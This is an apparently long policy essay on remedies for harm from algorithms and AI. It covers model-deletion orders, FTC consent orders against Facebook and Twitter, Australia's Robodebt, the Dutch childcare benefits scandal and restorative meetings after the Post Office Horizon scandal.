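In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) accepts much of the case for making companies delete the model as well as the data. He writes that deleting the data alone deters too little, because companies usually take data in order to use them. Fines are hard to set at the right level, and courts struggle to put a price on lost privacy. But he objects to the wording of the FTC's orders, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data means the whole model must be deleted.

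OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that total. If those works were still in copyright and the training were unlawful, the FTC's usual wording would require OpenAI to destroy the model, even though most of its customers use it for tasks such as writing code and translating documents. Unlawful use of a single 500-word blog post would have the same effect. Wilf-Townsend thinks no sensible person would invest in large models under such a rule.

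He also worries about what he calls holdup, in which anyone with a small claim can threaten a company's main asset. Suppose the invented company's only unlawful data were a novel it could have licensed for $5,000. Replacing the model at release with one trained without the novel would cost about $26 million, mostly in lost profit. If the novelist had a one-in-ten chance of winning a deletion order, the company might pay up to $2.6 million to settle, more than 500 times the price of the licence.

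Wilf-Townsend wants judges to begin by estimating how much of a model's value comes from unlawful data. If most of the value does, deletion is probably appropriate. If only a small part does, the judge should consider whether the company broke the law knowingly, how much harm the model would continue to cause, and who else depends on it. The judge should also ask whether a filter or further training would be enough.

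He compares this to cases about a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand if the intrusion is small, the builder did not know about it, and removing it would be expensive. The builder may then have to pay for the strip of land. For copyrighted text, a court could make the developer pay a fee each time its model produced something close to the original. It could set the fee above the actual harm to give the developer a reason to prevent such outputs. The court would need a reliable way to count these outputs and a rule for deciding which ones are too close to the original.

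A very large model consists almost entirely of small contributions. If judges consider each one separately, no author's work will be important enough to justify deletion, even if the developer took every work unlawfully. Wilf-Townsend recognises this problem and thinks class actions can deal with it by combining claims, as *Bartz* did for some 480,000 books. But people whose photographs or posts a developer has used may be much harder to identify than authors.

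Length would also be a misleading measure of a contribution. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality material, which they think includes professional journalism and edited books. Wilf-Townsend's test can allow for this because it is based on value, but the two sides in a lawsuit would probably estimate that value very differently. The test is easiest to apply at the extremes, such as a single novel in GPT-4's training data or a face-recognition model trained mainly on data from an app's users.

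His treatment of knowledge could also weaken deterrence. He would treat a lack of culpability as a reason against deletion, even for developers that were merely careless. That is fair to a developer that relied on a supplier's assurances, but it gives developers less reason to ask where a dataset came from. A judge could avoid this by sparing only developers that had made a serious effort to check.

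The danger Wilf-Townsend describes is still mostly hypothetical. He thinks the FTC's deletion orders were plausibly proportionate, and no court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote. He expects problems from private claimants, who have more to gain from an excessive threat than a public agency does. They can also accept payment from the company in return for not enforcing a deletion order, so for them the order is partly a way to set a price.

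The need for model deletion depends largely on what other remedies are available. Copyright damages can be many times what the developer gained, so deletion is less necessary in copyright cases. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it needs deletion more, but it has to act before the model is obsolete.

### Why organisations abandon algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to stop the use of an algorithm. The researchers searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted activists and other researchers, and built a timeline of each campaign from public sources. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. The researchers chose cases for their variety and for the amount of information available, so this 60% share is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed.

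Most of the abandoned systems ended when the organisation that made or used them decided to stop, without an order from a court or regulator. Press coverage often came shortly before the decision. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years on software that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to drop the project two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about a similar tool, and after a US senator had asked about racial bias.

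Courts and agencies took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose home-care budgets had been cut by an algorithm spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. New laws that banned a type of system took less time than lawsuits under older laws.

Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on other people. Users of a chatbot can see what it does, post about it and leave, while someone the police have identified with face-recognition software may not know that the software exists. This fits the deterrence model, since a company that sells to the public has more users to lose and is easier for critics to catch. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to abandon than software built into an agency's procedures, because the agency then had to train people to do the work again.

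The study cannot show that publicity caused these decisions, because journalists may be drawn to systems that are already failing and few organisations explained why they had stopped. Those that did often mentioned the harm, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts also played a part. The study is good evidence that organisations sometimes give up a system without being ordered to, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so or what would have happened without press coverage.

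### Companies already under an order

Facebook and Twitter both broke the rules again after regulators had issued orders against them, even though an order should deter its target most. The regulator is already watching the target and can penalize it for a breach.

Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011 over broken privacy promises. It paid nothing but agreed to keep its promises in future. It then let an app collect the data that Cambridge Analytica used, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for this and other violations. Rohit Chopra, who voted against the 2019 settlement as a commissioner, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Lessons from the FTC's Facebook Saga* that the company did not have to materially change its business. He points out that its shares rose when the settlement was announced. That suggests investors had feared something worse, but the $5 billion may still have affected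 the company's managers.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, now called Meta, had repeatedly violated the new order as well. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, criticized the agency for seeking to rewrite the order itself instead of asking a court to enforce it. The FTC later concluded in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that it had the power to do so. A lawyer for Meta has since told a federal judge that only his court has authority over the 2020 settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The threat of enforcement is much weaker if a company can spend years disputing who may enforce an order.

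After hackers broke into its systems, Twitter accepted an order in 2011 in which it promised not to mislead users about how it protected their information. But it then targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security. In 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty and accepted a new order lasting 20 years.

The company, now called X, wants to be released from that order. In its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), X Corp. says compliance has cost nearly $17 million so far and argues that the money and engineers would be better used on innovation, including AI. That is about $4 million a year for a company that Elon Musk agreed to buy for $44 billion. X also argues that everyone responsible for the old failures has left, and that Twitter found and disclosed the misuse itself. The last point deserves some weight, because a heavy penalty after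 a voluntary disclosure may discourage other companies from disclosing misuse.

X maintains that it has never violated the 2022 order, and an outside assessor approved by the FTC found no material failure to comply. The advocacy group Check My Ads points out that the FTC told Congress in 2024 that it was investigating possible violations. Budington (2026) objects in *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a company should not escape an order by changing its name. Three senators also urged the FTC to reject X's petition, according to MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026). The FTC does not seem to have made a decision since.

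Some observers conclude that FTC orders are too weak, and IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* asks whether they have become a "paper tiger". Others think they are too heavy. Bloomberg Law's opinion piece *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026) argues that two decades of supervision burden legitimate business. Both complaints may be justified, because an order can require a lot of paperwork from a company and still leave it free to collect the same data and sell the same advertisements. Chopra similarly argues that committees and compliance programmes are more expensive to monitor than clear restrictions on what a company may do.

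The histories of Facebook and Twitter show that an order and the threat of a large penalty do not always prevent another violation, but two cases cannot show how often orders fail. Regulators examine companies under orders more closely, so they are likely to find more violations there than at similar companies without orders. A company that obeys an order for 20 years also gets little attention. To measure the effect of an order, researchers would need to follow companies that received one and compare them with similar companies that did not.

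### One company or the whole industry

The clearest measurements of what a developer did after an order come from Meta's housing advertisements. Meta narrowed the racial gap in those advertisements, as the settlement required. The version it voluntarily extended to job and credit advertisements, which no one had the power to enforce, appeared much weaker.

A change by one customer may have no effect on the developer. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, but dozens of other American cities had contracts with the company. A month later, the company changed its name to Geolitica and dropped the phrase "predictive policing" from its slogan. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer stopped using it, but they report that another police-technology company acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property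 in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software.

The cost can also fall on the wrong organisation. After Arkansas used an algorithm to cut disabled people's home care, the state had to pay $460,000 to three of them. The vendor, interRAI, paid none of it, so it lost little apart from any damage to its reputation and future sales. A developer whose customers bear the legal risk has less reason to make its system safer, unless those customers demand it or courts hold both responsible.

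An order against one developer can influence other developers only by changing what they expect to happen to themselves. There is little evidence that deletion orders have done this. Clarifai, for instance, kept OkCupid users' photographs for more than five years after the FTC announced the Everalbum case. Other companies may have quietly cleaned up their training data because of the Everalbum order without outsiders knowing.

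Publicity about several companies at once appears to have worked in at least one case. The Gender Shades audit measured how accurately commercial face-analysis systems worked on people of different races and sexes. Many organisations cited it when they later suspended sales or use of facial recognition, though some of them may have had other reasons.

General rules are better suited to changing an industry because a company that obeys them does not lose ground to its rivals. Data-breach notice laws, which reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%, applied to every company that held the relevant data. Cities and states have also banned some uses of AI before they began, as Somerville, Massachusetts, did with facial recognition by city employees. But the bans that Johnson and colleagues found restricted the use of a technology, not its development, so a developer could keep the same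 product and sell it where no ban applied.

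## Which remedies restore the people harmed

An industry-wide rule may protect people from future harm, but it does nothing for someone who has already lost a home, a reputation or a child. How much a remedy can help that person depends mostly on what they lost. An agency can restore a cancelled benefit with one decision, but no court can undo the five months Angela Lipps spent in jail.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

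| Loss | Remedy that comes closest | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | A correction sent to the people who read the falsehood | Readers nobody can trace, and doubts that outlast the correction |
| Privacy | Deletion of the data, the copies and the models built from them | What other people have already seen or learned |
| A benefit or job | A new decision with back payment, or reinstatement | Evictions, debts and illness in the meantime |
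| Liberty | Release, and a finding that the person was innocent | The time in custody, and whatever the person lost during it |
| Creative work | An order to stop the copying, or a licence | Work already lost to imitations |
| A life | None; the family can get an explanation and an admission | The death |

Restoration comes closest where the loss was itself a decision or an entry in a record, because whoever made it can usually reverse it.

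Money compensates for the unauthorized use of creative work better than for most other losses, because authors and musicians already sell permission to use their work. But an author who would have refused permission at any price has lost control over her work, and only an order to stop using it can restore that control.

Families of people who died, such as Adam Raine's parents, often ask for a safer product. This does not restore anything they lost, but it may still matter a great deal to them.

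### What people want after the harm

There is little research on this question. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) reviewed work in psychology, law, philosophy and computing and concluded that researchers are not ready to say how to satisfy victims of AI harm. In most studies, such as Robbennolt's, members of the public react to an invented case.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three such studies with 1,153 participants in total. Participants put a lot of blame on both the developers of a harmful system and the people who used it to make decisions. If that holds for real victims, Lipps would still have a grievance against the company whose software suggested her name, even if Fargo's police apologized.

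In the same studies, a simple explanation of the system's decision had no effect on blame, but one that revealed discrimination by race or gender increased the blame on developers and users. Victims may still want explanations for other reasons, but a company should not expect disclosure to calm them.

Some participants thought it made no sense to blame the AI system, while others blamed it as much as the people behind it. In an earlier paper, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and other colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents but did not believe that doing so would deter anyone or satisfy the wish for retribution. This is a reason to doubt that deleting a model would satisfy the people it harmed, although the researchers did not ask about deletion.

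*AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, describes surveys in which participants preferred compensation and an apology about equally after an unintended error with severe consequences. It notes that researchers have rarely varied the amount of compensation, so nobody knows how large a payment would have to be before people stopped caring about the apology.

People seem to value a hearing even if it does not change the result, at least when little is at stake. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought a process fairer if they could give their views, even after the decision was final. They thought it fairer still if they spoke beforehand.

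Two studies of automated decisions differ on whether the reviewer has to be human. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues found that people preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. But participants also thought the fairest process was the one most likely to end in their favour, so they may have wanted a human partly because they expected a better result. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about automated loan decisions. The right to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. An official who only signs off on the software's answer probably does very little for the applicant.

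### Annulling a decision and making it again

A court can annul a government agency's decision that harmed someone. The law then generally treats the decision as if the agency had never made it, and a debt or refusal based on it is also cancelled. A court can't annul a chatbot's answer, because the answer has no legal force.

When a court finds an error in an agency's decision, it usually sends the case back to the agency instead of deciding it. The agency must then decide again without the error, and it may reach the same result for a better reason. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, explains that American law makes agencies keep records and give reasons because judges cannot match their expertise. An agency that can't explain how its software reached a score may therefore lose in court, but sending the case back helps the claimant only if the agency reviews it properly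 the second time. The issue will come up more often, since US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

An automated rule can make the same mistake in thousands of cases. If a court annuls one decision, the other people affected may never hear about it. The agency can provide a fuller remedy by reopening every similar case itself, as Australia and the Netherlands eventually did.

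### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency used from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The software used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in one half of the year and nothing in the other half, when she correctly received benefits. The software would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$500 a fortnight, and flag her for hiding income while on benefits. People in her position then had to prove the software wrong, often with payslips that were several years old.

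In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

A tribunal had begun rejecting these debts in 2017, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, and the welfare department neither appealed them nor gave up the method. Its software kept making the same mistake about other people until November 2019, when the government conceded in another Federal Court case that a woman named Deanna Amato did not owe the debt it had claimed.

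In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest, without requiring people to apply. This was a sensible way to reopen the cases because one faulty calculation had produced all of them and the government could find them in its own files.

The apologies improved over time. In June 2020 Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in Parliament for "any hurt or harm" in how the government had dealt with the issue, which was close to a partial apology. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The new government apologised in Parliament that August.

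Compensation took longest. A settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million to the refunds, an average of less than A$300 a person. The claimants' lawyers successfully challenged it because it did not reflect evidence that the Royal Commission later uncovered. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a judge approved a further A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026, almost seven years after the scheme ended. That included A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each.

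SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that appears to be the A$1.76 billion the government had no right to claim.

The robodebt compensation payments are due before the end of 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the law, people could lose benefits because they received compensation for a false debt.

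For some families, cancelling the debt did further harm. Jarrad Madgwick took his own life on 30 May 2019, within hours of receiving notice of a debt. In a petition, *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, his mother writes that the authorities raised the debt and waived it on the same day, 4 June, after she had reported his death. She says the government then used the waiver as a reason to exclude her from the class action.

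### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that thousands of parents repay childcare benefits and treated many of them as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Deleting the model would have left most of the causes of the harm in place. The model helped select people for checks, but officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency. Officials read the law to mean that a parent who could not document a small part of her costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could leave her owing tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Parents whom officials labelled as having acted with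 intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised, and his government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The state now uses that phrase to describe its own conduct, for example in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to the lower house of parliament.

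The Dutch state reopened each case by hand. Almost 70,000 parents applied and received a full reassessment, and by the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 people as victims. These figures come from written answers to members of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). A quick first check had turned down 14,805 of these victims, about a third. A quick check is useful for getting money to people early, but if the state had stopped there, it would have missed these parents.

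Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average after reassessment is about €40,400. Parents who lost more can ask for additional compensation. Almost 20,000 had done so by March 2026, but only about 3,300 of these claims were finished.

The state also cancelled €1.06 billion of debts to public bodies and paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each. Without these measures, much of the compensation would have gone to creditors. According to a document published by 1848.nl, a site that tracks the Dutch parliament, public debts qualify only if they arose before 31 December 2020, so families still owe any that arose later.

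Correcting the record has largely meant giving parents their files. The recovery agency redacted and supplied 13,547 files, some more than a thousand pages long. Supplying a file took 91 days on average in 2025 and 45 in early 2026. A parent can learn from the file whether officials labelled her as acting with intent or gross negligence, and she can ask for the decision behind the label.

Court orders did little to speed up the agency's decisions. Judges ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, almost four in five. The government wants to finish the financial recovery by the end of 2027 but is expected to miss that date too, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Each year of delay costs about €200 million.

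Parents gave the full reassessment an average mark of 7.1 out of 10, and only 12% gave it a failing mark. They rated the procedure for objecting to a decision much lower, with 41% giving it a failing mark. Just under half (47%) felt that the final decision on their objection did justice to their situation. Many of them had objected to a refusal, which probably explains part of the difference.

These scores measure satisfaction with a procedure. When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the state secretary said there was no figure.

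The Dutch are also still deciding who counts as a victim. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of a mother from whom the authority had reclaimed or withheld large sums over eight years. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the court saw the benefit rules as protecting the mother, so breaking them was not automatically a wrong to her children. But the court found that the state could have foreseen that the family would fall into serious need, and that it had a duty to consider the children's interests. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and has yet to decide what the children lost. They had already received a payment under a separate scheme for children, which the state considered sufficient.

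### The non-monetary parts without the money

Neither country tried apologies and corrections without payments, so their separate effects are hard to identify, though the order of events gives some clues. In Australia, Morrison's apology did not improve the claimants' legal position, but the Royal Commission's evidence helped raise the compensation from A$112 million to A$587 million. Disclosure was valuable there largely because it led to more compensation.

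Cancelling the debts had a more direct effect than an apology because it ended the demands. In the Netherlands, 242 parents used an emergency procedure meant to prevent eviction or the seizure of their belongings, neither of which an apology would have stopped.

The best evidence that people also value being heard is how parents in the Netherlands with additional losses choose to claim them. The state lets them enter their losses at an online desk called MijnHerstel or tell their story to SGH, a foundation that works out the damage from their account. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the online desk can make an offer within a month, while SGH takes three times as long. Four in five parents still choose SGH.

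Parents may also expect more money through SGH, where settlements have averaged more than €76,000. In questions published by Officiële bekendmakingen, members of parliament compared an earlier SGH average of €72,937 with €26,000 from an official committee that also assessed additional losses. The online desk and SGH now apply the same rules, but a parent who has heard about the larger payments might reasonably prefer SGH even if she doesn't want to tell her story.

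The demand has also made SGH slower. By September 2026 parents were waiting 180 days before it took up their claims, according to *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026). SGH was completing about 300 cases a month but needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target. Listening to each parent takes staff time, which keeps other parents waiting for money.

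### Who takes part in choosing the remedy

The people harmed seldom choose the remedy. In the incidents that Xiao and colleagues counted, those people appeared mostly as protesters and plaintiffs. The FTC's settlement over OkCupid's photographs gave nothing to the people pictured. Someone who does negotiate, like Robert Williams in Detroit, may have to give up the change he wants most. In a class action, a few representatives and their lawyers agree to terms for everyone, and the other members can usually only object or leave the class.

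The Dutch parents had more say because they could choose between two routes, but the ministry designed both and closed applications for most parents on 31 March 2026. Another 286 applied in the following two months, and officials must decide whether each delay was excusable.

After the Post Office scandal, Britain asked victims what they wanted before designing part of the remedy. From 1999, Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls at local post offices. Horizon was not AI, but the Post Office trusted its figures over the postmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. More than 900 were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once, which was faster than sending each one to an appeal court.

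In September 2025 the Restorative Justice Council, an independent British charity, began asking people harmed by the Post Office what else they needed. *Rebuilding Trust* (Simon, 2025) reports on two weeks of sessions and written submissions involving 145 people. They wanted personal written apologies, cleared names, full compensation and the truth from officials who had known about the faults. They also wanted recognition for spouses and children, and some thought that senior leaders who had hidden the problems should return their bonuses. Participants chose to take part, so people who wanted nothing more to do with the Post Office are probably missing.

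Some of these requests cost little, and a court would not have thought of them. The BBC's *Post Office justice measures could include special stamp for victims* reports that postmasters suggested a commemorative stamp. Young people affected by the Dutch benefits scandal helped an artist paint a mural in Utrecht. Public symbols like these may help restore a person's reputation, especially if neighbours saw the original disgrace, but they would insult someone still waiting for compensation.

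### Restorative meetings

In a restorative meeting, a trained facilitator brings together the people harmed and those responsible, if both agree. The victims describe what happened and ask questions. Those responsible answer and may apologise or offer to repair the harm.

The Horizon programme has offered postmasters and their families meetings with the Post Office, Fujitsu and the government since April 2026. They can attend alone or in a group and receive apologies in person, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2026). Those who do not want a meeting can exchange letters or talk to a trained listener. The Restorative Justice Council runs the programme, and the three organisations are paying for it for up to five years at first. No results seem to have appeared yet, so it is too early to know whether the meetings help.

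There seems to be no public example of a facilitated meeting between an AI developer and a group of people its system harmed. Sam Altman wrote to Tumbler Ridge, and Robby Starbuck became an adviser to Meta, but neither the letter nor the advisory role gave other victims a chance to question the company.

Critics can object that restorative meetings are too easy on the company. Listening for a few hours takes little effort and may produce good publicity, while victims who have accepted an apology may feel less able to press their claims. Postmasters complained to the Council about Fujitsu's "silence" while the company continued to win government contracts. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee was still exchanging letters with Fujitsu about new and extended contracts, according to UK Parliament's *Post Office Horizon scandal*. Fujitsu will agree how much it contributes to the compensation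 only after the public inquiry has finished.

The Restorative Justice Council replies that its programme does not replace compensation, legal accountability or reform. Its *Putting Postmasters at the Centre of the Horizon Response* adds that taking part is voluntary and that being heard is itself part of justice. Fujitsu's payments for the programme are separate from its contribution to compensation, so the company cannot count one towards the other.

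This is a good answer as long as the other remedies arrive. A postmaster who has been cleared and fairly paid can meet Fujitsu without giving anything up, but one who is still waiting for both has more reason to suspect that the meeting is a substitute. An AI company holding such a meeting could reduce that suspicion by first paying undisputed claims and promising not to use anything said there against the victims in court. It would also need to send someone with the authority to change the product, because many of the people harmed would ask for changes.
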